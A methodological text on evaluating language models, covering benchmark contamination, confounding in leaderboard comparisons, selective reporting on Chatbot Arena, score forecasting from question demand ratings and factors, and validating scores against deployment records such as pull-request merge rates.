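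Bordt and Pawelczyk's mathematics experiment comes closer to showing a gain in ability. After training on the synthetic problems, their model solved some that needed more steps than any it had seen, so it could not have been repeating stored solutions. The improvement on these longer problems was small but statistically clear. The result supports a claim about this type of problem, but a claim about mathematics in general would need gains on other kinds of questions.

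The format of leaked questions can affect a model's score as much as their content. Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande questions as multiple-choice questions and others as sentences with the blank filled in. When they tested a model in the format it had not seen, it did worse on the leaked questions than on new ones. A developer who claims that a training method improves an ability should therefore test the trained model on questions written after the training data were collected, by different people and in more than one format.

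The result also depends on the comparison model's training data. If that model trains on ordinary web text while the other trains on well-written mathematics problems, the other may improve on every mathematics test even if there is nothing special about its method. Giving the comparison model the same number of equally good problems would separate the effect of the method from that of the extra mathematics training.

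## Comparisons of models that already exist

Researchers can look for the causes of score differences by comparing models that companies and universities have already released, instead of training their own. This costs little and can include the largest models, but nobody assigned the training methods at random. The model at the top of a leaderboard may differ from the one below it in training data, size, release date, fine-tuning and harness, and any of these could explain the gap between their scores.

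### How training data can create a gap

Suppose that developers use two model designs, A and B. Models with design A score 70 if their training data included material that resembles the test and 50 if it did not. Models with design B score 71 and 51. Design B is therefore one point better in either case. But only 20% of the A models had test-like data, compared with 80% of the B models, so the averages are

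A: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54

B: 0.8 × 71 + 0.2 × 51 = 67

A leaderboard would show a gap of 13 points, and 12 of them would come from the training data.

This could easily happen if B is the newer design. In a causal diagram, an arrow means that one factor directly influences another. Here, release date has an arrow to design, because newer models tend to use newer designs, and another to training data, because developers have increasingly chosen data with benchmarks in mind. Design and training data each have an arrow to score. The arrow from design to score represents the design's effect, but a back route also connects the two, from design to release date to training data to score. Release date and training data are the confounders on this route, and they would make B look better even if the design had no effect. König and colleagues describe this problem in research on why newer models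 need less computing power to reach a given score. Better designs may be the reason, but the training data changed over the same period.

### Adjusting for a confounder

A researcher can adjust for training data by comparing A and B models separately among models trained on test-like data and among models trained without it, then averaging the two differences. In the example, both differences are one point, so the adjusted gap is one point. This works only if each group contains both designs, a condition called positivity.

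The researcher also has to know which models were trained on the data. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that most developers publish no figures on how much of a test appeared in the training data, and that outsiders can't measure the overlap without access to that data.

A developer could miss the confounder even with access to its own records. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the open model Olmo 3 on worked solutions to murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised its accuracy from 66% to 87%. Fine-tuning on solutions to altered versions of the mysteries raised it to about 86%, and a search for exact copies would have missed those versions. The solutions came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo 3 may also have become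 better at this kind of puzzle.

When nobody has recorded a confounder, researchers can still calculate how much it might matter, which is called sensitivity analysis. If test-like data add the same number of points to both designs, then

false gap = (share of B models with the data − share of A models with the data) × points added

Suppose a researcher sees only the 13-point gap and knows from experiments that test-like data add 20 points. The data could explain the whole gap if the two shares differed by 65 percentage points. If the researcher knows only that the B share is between 0 and 70 points higher, the false gap is between 0 and 14 points, and B's true advantage is between −1 and 13. Frauen and colleagues call this kind of approach partial identification. The range for B's advantage includes the correct answer of one point but also includes zero, so these facts are not enough to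 show that B is better.

### Giving every model the same preparation

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) presents a method of adjusting for training data that nobody had recorded. The researchers define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. Without using the benchmark's own questions, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to pretraining or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers consider these practices acceptable or at least unavoidable.

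They compared 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but not fine-tuning, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. The researchers estimated the computing power behind each model as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + error

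Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the computing power, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. The researchers chose that date because developers had begun to mention training on the test task in their reports. Moving the date by two months did not change the conclusion.

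The newer models scored 7.3 points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests.

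As a check, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models to create a gap between the copies and the originals. They then fine-tuned both groups further, which removed the gap. The table gives the size of each gap in points, regardless of which group was ahead.

| Comparison | Test | Gap before | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
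| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without fine-tuning | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without fine-tuning | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models | MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Newer and older models | MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The adjustment worked less well on the last two tests, where the remaining gaps were statistically significant. One reason may be that MMLU Pro has ten answer options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. With MMLU Pro cut to four options, the remaining gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

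The confounder also affected comparisons unrelated to dates. Models trained on both English and Chinese text scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU and 12.5 points higher on GSM8K than those trained mainly on English. Equal fine-tuning reduced both gaps to about one point, so the original gaps were weak evidence that Chinese text improves reasoning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that individual rankings also changed, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and that one model moved by 21.

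### Knowledge or skill with multiple choice?

Another experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues helps explain the gap on MMLU. On ARC-Challenge, the school science test, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, testers usually check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In this form, newer models had no clear advantage. When they listed the options and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same in both forms, so memorised answers alone can't explain the lead.

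Removing the listed options from MMLU questions had the opposite effect, shrinking the gap between newer and older models to less than one point. This is the study's best evidence because it doesn't depend on fine-tuning. It strongly suggests that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not know much more than older models trained with equal computing power.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

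Researchers call an ability emergent when small models do no better than guessing and larger ones improve sharply. Among the older models, MMLU performance began to improve sharply at about 1.3 × 10²² computing operations. After these models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, the improvement began at 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 23 times fewer. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of the number of operations also fitted much better, with R² rising from 0.63 to 0.95.

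The change on GSM8K was similar but smaller. After training on 320,000 examples, R² was only 0.86, and models below about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations still did little better than guessing. Training on the test task therefore moves the threshold but may not remove it. Even so, a sharp jump on a leaderboard does not prove that an ability requires a certain scale, because smaller models may only be unfamiliar with the task.

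### Does equal fine-tuning change the question?

König and colleagues object that the adjusted scores measure how well a model adapts to the test, when a researcher may want to know what pretraining did for it. Suppose one model scores 70 as released and 75 after fine-tuning, while another scores 50 and 75. They are equally good for a company that will fine-tune the model it chooses, but the first is much better for a company that will use the model as released.

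Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, accept that the adjustment changes the question and call the adjusted score a measure of "model potential". In an earlier version of the paper, they applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks and found that the models' rankings were much more consistent across benchmarks. They recommend using the method alongside ordinary testing, which is still the better guide to how a model performs as released.

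Another problem is that fine-tuning may teach the ability the test is supposed to measure. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems could help older models catch up whether the newer ones had learned mathematics or only the style of the test. The results are therefore good evidence that newer models led on GSM8K because of what they had practised, but much weaker evidence that the newer models were no better at mathematics.

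The estimates also leave room for other causes. In a separate causal analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated that the part of the newer models' lead not due to training on the test task was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2 points. The 95% interval for GSM8K extends about six points either way, so better designs could have contributed several points there without being detected.

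The same fine-tuning may also be less effective for some models than for others. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) raises this concern, which matters here because newer models tend to train on more text for their size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked whether their settings favoured older models by giving each newer model the learning rate that produced its best MMLU score. The newer models went from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead, so unsuitable settings probably don't explain most of the result on MMLU.

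### Models fine-tuned for reasoning

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applies the same idea to models that other teams fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. Those teams reported that their versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model.

Wang and Heckel first used reinforcement learning to train each model on a single problem with a known answer, which taught it the answer format. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it whenever its response matched the one it gave most often. After this training, the average gap almost disappeared. Models did about as well on questions they had not been trained on, so they had not merely adapted to particular questions.

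New learning explains this result less well than it explains the GSM8K result, because rewarding a model's most common response mainly strengthens what the model already tends to do. The result suggests that much of the base model's apparent weakness was unfamiliarity with the task. Some of the 27 points may have come from differences in testing, since the original scores came from several teams' papers.

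DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept its lead, so fine-tuning gains do not always come from familiarity.

Wang and Heckel also found that scores adjusted by ordinary fine-tuning can depend on the choice of training dataset. When they fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four mathematics datasets in turn, its accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by over 16%. With their own method, accuracy varied by less than 1% when they changed the starting problem. A researcher who adjusts scores by fine-tuning should therefore try several datasets before concluding that two models are equal.

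Preparing every model equally before a test could also reduce the reward for tailoring models to a benchmark. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses leaderboards as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no developer could do better by changing only its own. If testers tune every model before the test, there is exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and in it models are ranked by their underlying quality.

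### Publishing only the best score

Confounding can mislead readers even when developers publish every score. Publishing only the best scores also adds error from chance. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes the highest score. Each score has a random error, and the chance that a given error is below 1.5 standard errors is 0.933. The chance that all ten errors are below that level is 0.933¹⁰, or 0.50. The published score therefore has a 50% chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too high, and on average it is 1.54 standard errors too high.

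Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found the conditions for such selection on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena is not strictly a benchmark, because users supply the prompts, but the same selection can affect any test. The statistical formula that converts votes into scores assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of each model's results.

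Singh and colleagues examined about two million Chatbot Arena contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the operators let some companies test variants privately and withhold scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

Researchers entered the same model twice, without telling the operators, to measure the effect of chance. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so chance could easily produce a 17-point difference. At that standard error, the highest-scoring of ten identical models would land about 17 points above its true score on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 22 points above.

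Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the best score partly means choosing a better model. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. If the true quality of ten variants had a standard deviation of 11 points, equal to the standard error of their scores, the highest score would be about 24 points above the average. About half of that lead would come from better quality and half from chance.

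This selection can lead researchers to credit a company's training method with an advantage that came from repeated testing, because companies that test many variants are more likely to publish a high score. Collecting more published scores doesn't solve this, because correcting the error requires the scores that companies withheld.

Access to Chatbot Arena's data is a more ordinary confounder. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

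### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the researchers' findings and defends the leaderboard's integrity, but also says improvements are planned. It says Arena shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this gives users a better experience. In a statement quoted in the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, LMArena said it had helped Meta test models before release, as it had helped many other providers.

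Showing users the best models is reasonable, but it gives the leading companies more data. Offering private tests to many providers is fairer than offering them to a few, but each provider can still publish a lucky score. The operators could remove the luck by scoring the released model only on votes cast after private testing. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting how many variants each provider can test at once, for example to three.

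The model on the leaderboard also has to be the one people can use. The same news article reports that Meta's Maverick reached second place in April 2025 and then disappointed users. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the public one.

### What released models can still show

A comparison can correctly describe which models score higher even when confounding obscures why. Newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' sample did score higher at equal computing power, and someone choosing a model to use as released could benefit from that whatever the cause. The researchers also found that Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B. The two took similar amounts of computing power to train, but Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters and is much cheaper to run.

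Comparisons can also show that a causal claim lacks support. The Qwen 1.5 models at first seemed to use computing power far better than the Pythia models, which did no better than guessing. After equal fine-tuning, the relationship between computing power and score was almost the same in the two families. Qwen's original lead is therefore not enough to show that its design is better.

The average effect of a design change across released models may not apply to a particular developer's models, even when the comparison is free of confounding. If the change adds four points in half of all model families and nothing in the others, the average effect is two points, which is wrong for every family. A developer can use the average as a reason to try the change, but has to test it with its own training recipe.

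DeepSeek-R1-Distill may have kept its lead because it learned from a stronger model, or because of something else in its training data. To find out which, a researcher could train several copies of one base model on the stronger model's solutions and several others on a weaker model's solutions to the same problems, then compare both groups on new problems.

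## Predicting scores on benchmarks and questions left out

A company choosing a model may only need to predict how well each one will do on untested tasks, without knowing why one scores higher than another. Researchers check such forecasts with held-out prediction, in which they hide some results, predict them from the rest, and compare the predictions with the hidden results.

Predicting scores that were left out is a stricter test than fitting known scores, because a flexible enough formula can fit any set of scores. Suppose a researcher has ten models' scores on a coding benchmark and nine irrelevant facts about each model, such as the number of letters in its name. A regression on those facts will almost always reproduce all ten scores exactly (R² = 1) but be useless for predicting an eleventh model's score. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the models into five groups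 and predict each group's scores with a formula fitted to the other four, so no model influences the formula that predicts its own score.

### What to leave out

A held-out test supports different claims depending on what the researchers hide. The easiest option is to hide individual scores scattered through a table.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, about 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its method predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, and for each prediction it could use the same model's other results and other models' results on the same benchmark. The method is suited to filling gaps in a table of scores, but companies choose which scores to publish, so unpublished scores may be harder to predict.

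Hiding models more closely resembles the launch of a new one. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) predicted models' scores on an image benchmark from their scores on 13 or 14 others. Depending on the benchmark, the average error was 11 to 21 points when the method learned from one model and 4 to 10 points when it learned from the largest number, 64 or 128. The method needs dozens of models' scores on the target benchmark, so it can't forecast results on a benchmark nobody has run. To test that kind of forecast, researchers have to hide every result on a benchmark and predict the results from its questions.

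Testing a forecast of future results requires splitting the data by date. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), Claude estimated systems' accuracy from their names, a few public facts and a few sample questions. On seven benchmarks older than Claude's training cutoff, the estimates explained 50% to 89% of the differences between systems. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, estimates made without sample questions ranked the systems little better than sorting them by release date. Information about the older results may have been in Claude's training data, and leaving those results out of the prompt would not remove that advantage. The lack of sample questions may also explain part of the drop.

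### Ranking and calibration

A forecast can rank questions correctly and still give the wrong probabilities, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. One forecaster gives every question a 60% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their AUC is 0.5 because they don't separate the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Another forecaster gives 51% to each question the model gets right and 49% to each one it gets wrong. The AUC is a perfect 1, but every probability is 49 percentage points too low or too high.

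The expected calibration error measures such gaps by sorting the forecasts into bands and averaging the difference between the forecast and the actual share of right answers in each band. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result, combines calibration and ranking. Both forecasters get about 0.24, close to the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. A company deciding which requests to send to a cheaper model mainly needs a good ranking, while one estimating how many errors its staff will have to correct needs good calibration.

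### How the answer can leak into the prediction

Suppose models' scores on twelve benchmarks are uncorrelated. If a researcher averages each model's twelve scores and uses the average to predict its score on the first benchmark, the correlation will be about 1/√12, or 0.29, only because the average includes that score. With two benchmarks, it would be 0.71.

Factors can leak the answer in the same way, because their weights are fitted to reproduce the whole table. The safe procedure is to remove the target benchmark, estimate the factor weights from the training models alone, and then apply those weights to the hidden models. Removing the target is not enough if the hidden models' other scores still influence the weights. Near-copies can also leak the answer. If the same model is in the training group at one reasoning setting and in the hidden group at another, the training data already include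 a score very close to the answer.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the questions instead of a table of scores. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. A 19th rating is the chance that a guess will fail, which is 75% for a question with four options. In a classic psychology test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will look for it. That question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

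GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its agreement with a consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

To build a model's ability profile, the researchers keep, for each demand, only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of the demand. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. On knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of 3,785 questions right and had an ability of 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would push its accuracy below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Unlike θ in an item response model, this ability estimate doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

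A model's ability score depends on how the researchers draw the curve. They add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume the model always fails, and give it half of the total weight. The rubrics don't distinguish between levels above 5, so an ability score of 7 depends heavily on that assumption.

### How well the ratings predict

For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which averages many decision trees, for each of 15 models. Each forest estimates the chance that its model will answer a question correctly from the question's 19 ratings. They compared these forests with a random forest that used numerical summaries of the question's words, and with a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's full text. The table gives the average AUC, with the calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate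 models.

| Hidden results | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama did, although their probabilities were more accurate. The ratings had a clear advantage on new benchmarks, where the word summaries did worse than guessing. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

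The forecasts got worse most sharply for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, AUC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which leaves few failures to learn from. That shortage would be worse for today's models, which are much stronger than o1.

Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This looks like a misreading of the AUC for familiar tasks, which was 0.882 and 0.870 for those two models. On new tasks, it was 0.852 and 0.843. AUC also differs from accuracy, which is the share of forecasts that are correct. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate but have an AUC of 0.5.

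As with θ, successful forecasts do not show what the profiles measure. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) predicted success from only three ratings: how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess. The average AUC was still 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. They also tried a simple formula that compares a model's ability with the question's demand on each scale and combines the results. The best version had an AUC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106, much worse than the random forests on familiar tasks. The evidence therefore supports using the ratings for prediction more strongly than it supports treating the profiles as measurements.

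Zhou and colleagues also say their method allows causal explanation. If a question demands level 4 of an ability and the model has level 2, they would attribute the model's failure to that gap. But questions that demand more logic often demand more of other things too. A test of the explanation would need to raise one demand while holding the others fixed.

### One overall score or several factors?

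Other forecasts start from scores. An early example is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers had usually found them by training a series of models, but Ruan and colleagues used existing models. They reduced a table of benchmark scores to a few underlying capabilities and used these to predict performance on more complex tasks. Each capability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Zhou and colleagues point out that this method can forecast a new model's average score on a benchmark already in the analysis, but not its answers to new questions.

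In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used data from the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026 to test whether several factors predict better than one overall score. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning their tasks resemble paid work. GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests work at a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test agents that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The main results are based on only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

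When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that the benchmarks share. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor (R² = 0.505). Adjusting the scores for release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points, just short of the 15-point threshold that Zhu had set in advance. The 95% interval matters more than this narrow miss, since it runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7.

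The planned rule for choosing the number of factors gave only one, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. In the three-factor version, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, but a test of general knowledge did too, so "economic ability" is a doubtful name for that factor.

Zhu then predicted the scores of models held out of the training group on each economic benchmark from their results on the other eleven, re-estimating the factors for each training group. The plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variation, and three factors explained 80.8%. With each benchmark's variance set to 1, the factors had a mean squared error 0.037 lower than the average did (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), a reduction of about a sixth. The gain was almost the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, so near-copies of the same model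 do not explain it.

Those figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights. With tree-based learners, the three factors did worse than the plain average, increasing the squared error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Trees approximate a straight line with a series of steps, and 96 models provide few cases for each step. The tree-based learners were less accurate than ridge regression even when given only the average, so there is good reason to prefer the linear result. But Zhu's plan had not specified a learner, so the advantage of several factors is less certain than its interval suggests.

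The gain also appeared outside economic tasks, averaging 0.048 on the other eight benchmarks. It may not require several abilities, because a regression on three factors can give more weight to the benchmarks that best predict the target, while the plain average counts every benchmark equally.

### Why the two tests can disagree

The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form their own factor, and the predictive test checks whether adding factors reduces prediction errors. A small factor can reduce these errors even if the economic benchmarks don't form a separate factor.

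Zhu's rule for counting factors uses eigenvalues, which divide the total variation among separate dimensions. With twelve benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. The first was 9.53, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second was 0.91, but it had to exceed 1.57 to count as a factor, a level that random data of the same size would rarely reach. That threshold was 64% of the variation left after the first eigenvalue.

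Suppose four benchmarks share an extra ability that accounts for 4% of the variation in each. This adds at most 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 to an eigenvalue, far too little to pass. But a forecaster who knew each model's level of that ability could reduce the squared error on any of the four by 0.04, about the gain that Zhu found. A gain this small can be statistically clear because both forecasts cover the same models, so their shared errors cancel out.

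The failed structural test is therefore evidence against a large second factor, but not against a small one. The predictive test doesn't show that economic benchmarks add anything of their own, because when one was hidden, the other three were always among the predictors. Zhu notes that hiding all four together would be a sharper test.

### Why forecasts help less among similar models

A high correlation across all models can be nearly useless for choosing between the best ones. Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.90 with another test. If the other test's variance is 1, the benchmark accounts for 0.90² = 0.81 of it, and the remaining 0.19 is error. Now take only the leading models, whose benchmark scores have one fifth of the spread. If the relation is linear and the error stays the same, the explained part shrinks to 0.81/25 = 0.032, and the correlation becomes

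√(0.032 / (0.032 + 0.19)) ≈ 0.38

Statisticians call this restricted range. Suppose the other test's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models. Forecasts based on the benchmark are then typically off by 8.7 points, both across all models and among the leading ones. Across all models, that is much better than guessing the average, which would typically be off by 20 points. Among the leading models, it is only slightly better than guessing their average, which would be off by 9.4 points.

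Zhu's data cover a wide range of models, and release timing and scale explained 46% of the variation in economic scores without scores from any other benchmark. A buyer comparing models released in the same month can't rely on that information and should ask how accurate the forecast is among similar models.

### Ranking agents by how well their results hold up

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose ranking AI agents by what they call predictive validity, the correlation between ranks on a benchmark's own scenarios and ranks on others. Their field is industrial maintenance. They would test agents on fresh scenarios of the same kind, on types of equipment left out of the original ranking, and on reworded requests. Their score for an agent is

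PV = α × average score − β × variation in rank − γ × spread of scores

The variation in rank is measured across the new tests, and the spread is the interquartile range of the agent's scores on individual scenarios. Patel and colleagues have not yet set the weights α, β and γ or run the experiment.

The paper's best evidence that rankings may not carry over from public to hidden scores comes from a competition with 149 teams. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.69 among 20 teams on the planning track, but −0.13 among 13 teams on the execution track, with an interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. That interval rules out a nearly unchanged order but is too wide to distinguish a moderate correlation from none. The correlation could also be low because the teams' agents were about equally good, which would restrict the range of scores.

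Testing on unfamiliar scenarios is worthwhile. In one study that Patel and colleagues cite, the pass rate was 84.1% for problems with bearings and 42.7% for problems with motors, even though the scenarios had the same format. The formula is harder to justify because it can penalize better agents for varying. An agent that comes ninth on every test has no variation in rank, while one that comes first, fourth and second loses points despite doing better every time. If scenarios are marked only as pass or fail, the interquartile range is 1 for an agent that passes 60% of them and 0 for one that passes 20%, so only the better agent is penalized. It would be simpler to rank agents by their average on the unfamiliar scenarios and report stability separately.

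### Another benchmark is still a benchmark

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on real outcomes, such as how often operators overrule an agent. Readers may miss this gap because the paper uses the term "predictive validity", which in psychology normally means how well a test predicts an outcome outside the test.

Benchmarks can predict one another for reasons unrelated to performance at work. Suppose 40% of the variation in each of two benchmarks comes from ability, 40% from familiarity with tests, and 20% from chance. The benchmarks then correlate at 0.8. If ability also accounts for 40% of the variation in results at a company, and familiarity with tests for none, each benchmark correlates with those results at only 0.4. Using one benchmark to predict held-out scores on the other would not reveal this difference.

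Zhu's factors predicted GDPval scores with an R² of 0.88. This is probably more useful to an employer than a forecast of exam results, because GDPval's tasks resemble professional work. But it only predicts which model's work the judges will prefer on GDPval. Someone would still have to count corrections in an office to find out whether the same model's work needs the fewest.

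## Checking scores against expert review and deployment records

Records of real outcomes, such as how many corrections a model's work needed, are the most direct evidence for a predictive reading if they come from the same users, tasks and conditions the prediction is about. Target-matched validation means checking a score against such records.

### Naming the target

The forecast "This model will resolve 60% of our issues" is too vague to check. The forecaster has to specify who will use the system, for which tasks, with which model version and harness, over what period, and what outcome counts as success. A better forecast would be "In March, the payments team will give every new bug report to this model in this harness, and reviewers will accept 60% of its solutions without changes," which the team could check at the end of the month by counting the accepted solutions.

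Each of these details can change the result. If the team gives the model only the bugs that look easy, the share will be higher. If the provider replaces the model mid-month, the count will combine results from two systems. If "success" means that a solution eventually goes into the product, it will include solutions that programmers had to repair first. Writing the details down in advance also stops the forecaster from later picking whichever outcome best fits the forecast.

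### Adjusting a score for the mix of tasks

Most companies have no records for a new model, but many know what kinds of work they do. If a benchmark reports results by type of task, a company can reweight them:

target success = Σ wₖ × sₖ

Here wₖ is the share of task type k in the company's work, and sₖ is the model's success rate on that type in the test. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. On an even mix, it solves 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. At a company where 80% of the tasks are easy, its forecast success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

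Post-stratification reweights scores so that each group of questions counts in proportion to its share of a target population. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses it because its method of rewriting prompts can lose more hard questions than easy ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmark makers publish scores weighted by real use where they can, since a plain average doesn't account for how often people need each kind of task.

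The formula assumes that the success rate within each type is the same in use as in the test, and that the test includes every type that occurs in use. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes the same assumptions for its "deployment-weighted scores". Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call such conditions "licensing assumptions" because they let researchers apply a result from one setting to another. They complain that researchers more often list "threats", the things that might go wrong, which looks prudent but doesn't establish when a result does carry over.

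If the company's hard tasks are harder than the benchmark's and the model solves only 10% of them, the 78% forecast should have been 74%. If the benchmark omits a type of task, the forecast can only be a range. For example, if 70% of the work is easy, 20% is hard, and 10% is database migrations, which the benchmark doesn't test, the tested types contribute 69 percentage points and the migrations add between 0 and 10. The forecast is therefore 69% to 79%.

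Reweighting can also widen the margin of error. Suppose the benchmark has 450 easy items and 50 hard ones, so the model scores 84% with a standard error of 1.6 points. For a company whose tasks are half hard, the forecast is 60% and its standard error is

√(0.5² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 450 + 0.5² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points

The error doubles because half of the forecast now depends on only 50 items. Narrower task types make it more plausible that success rates carry over, but leave fewer items in each type.

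### What real merge records show

Deployment records show how much the mix of tasks can affect the success rate. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI coding agents submitted on GitHub. Projects merged (accepted into their code) 84% of those that changed documentation, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. At these rates, a project that receives nine documentation changes for every performance improvement would merge 81% of the two types combined, and a project with the opposite ratio would merge 58%.

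Neither project should rely on those figures for a particular agent. Projects merged 92% of documentation changes from OpenAI's Codex but 61% of those from GitHub's Copilot, and Codex accounted for about two thirds of all pull requests. This difference does not show that Codex writes better documentation, because the two agents' users may have differed in which projects they worked on and how carefully they checked the changes before submitting them.

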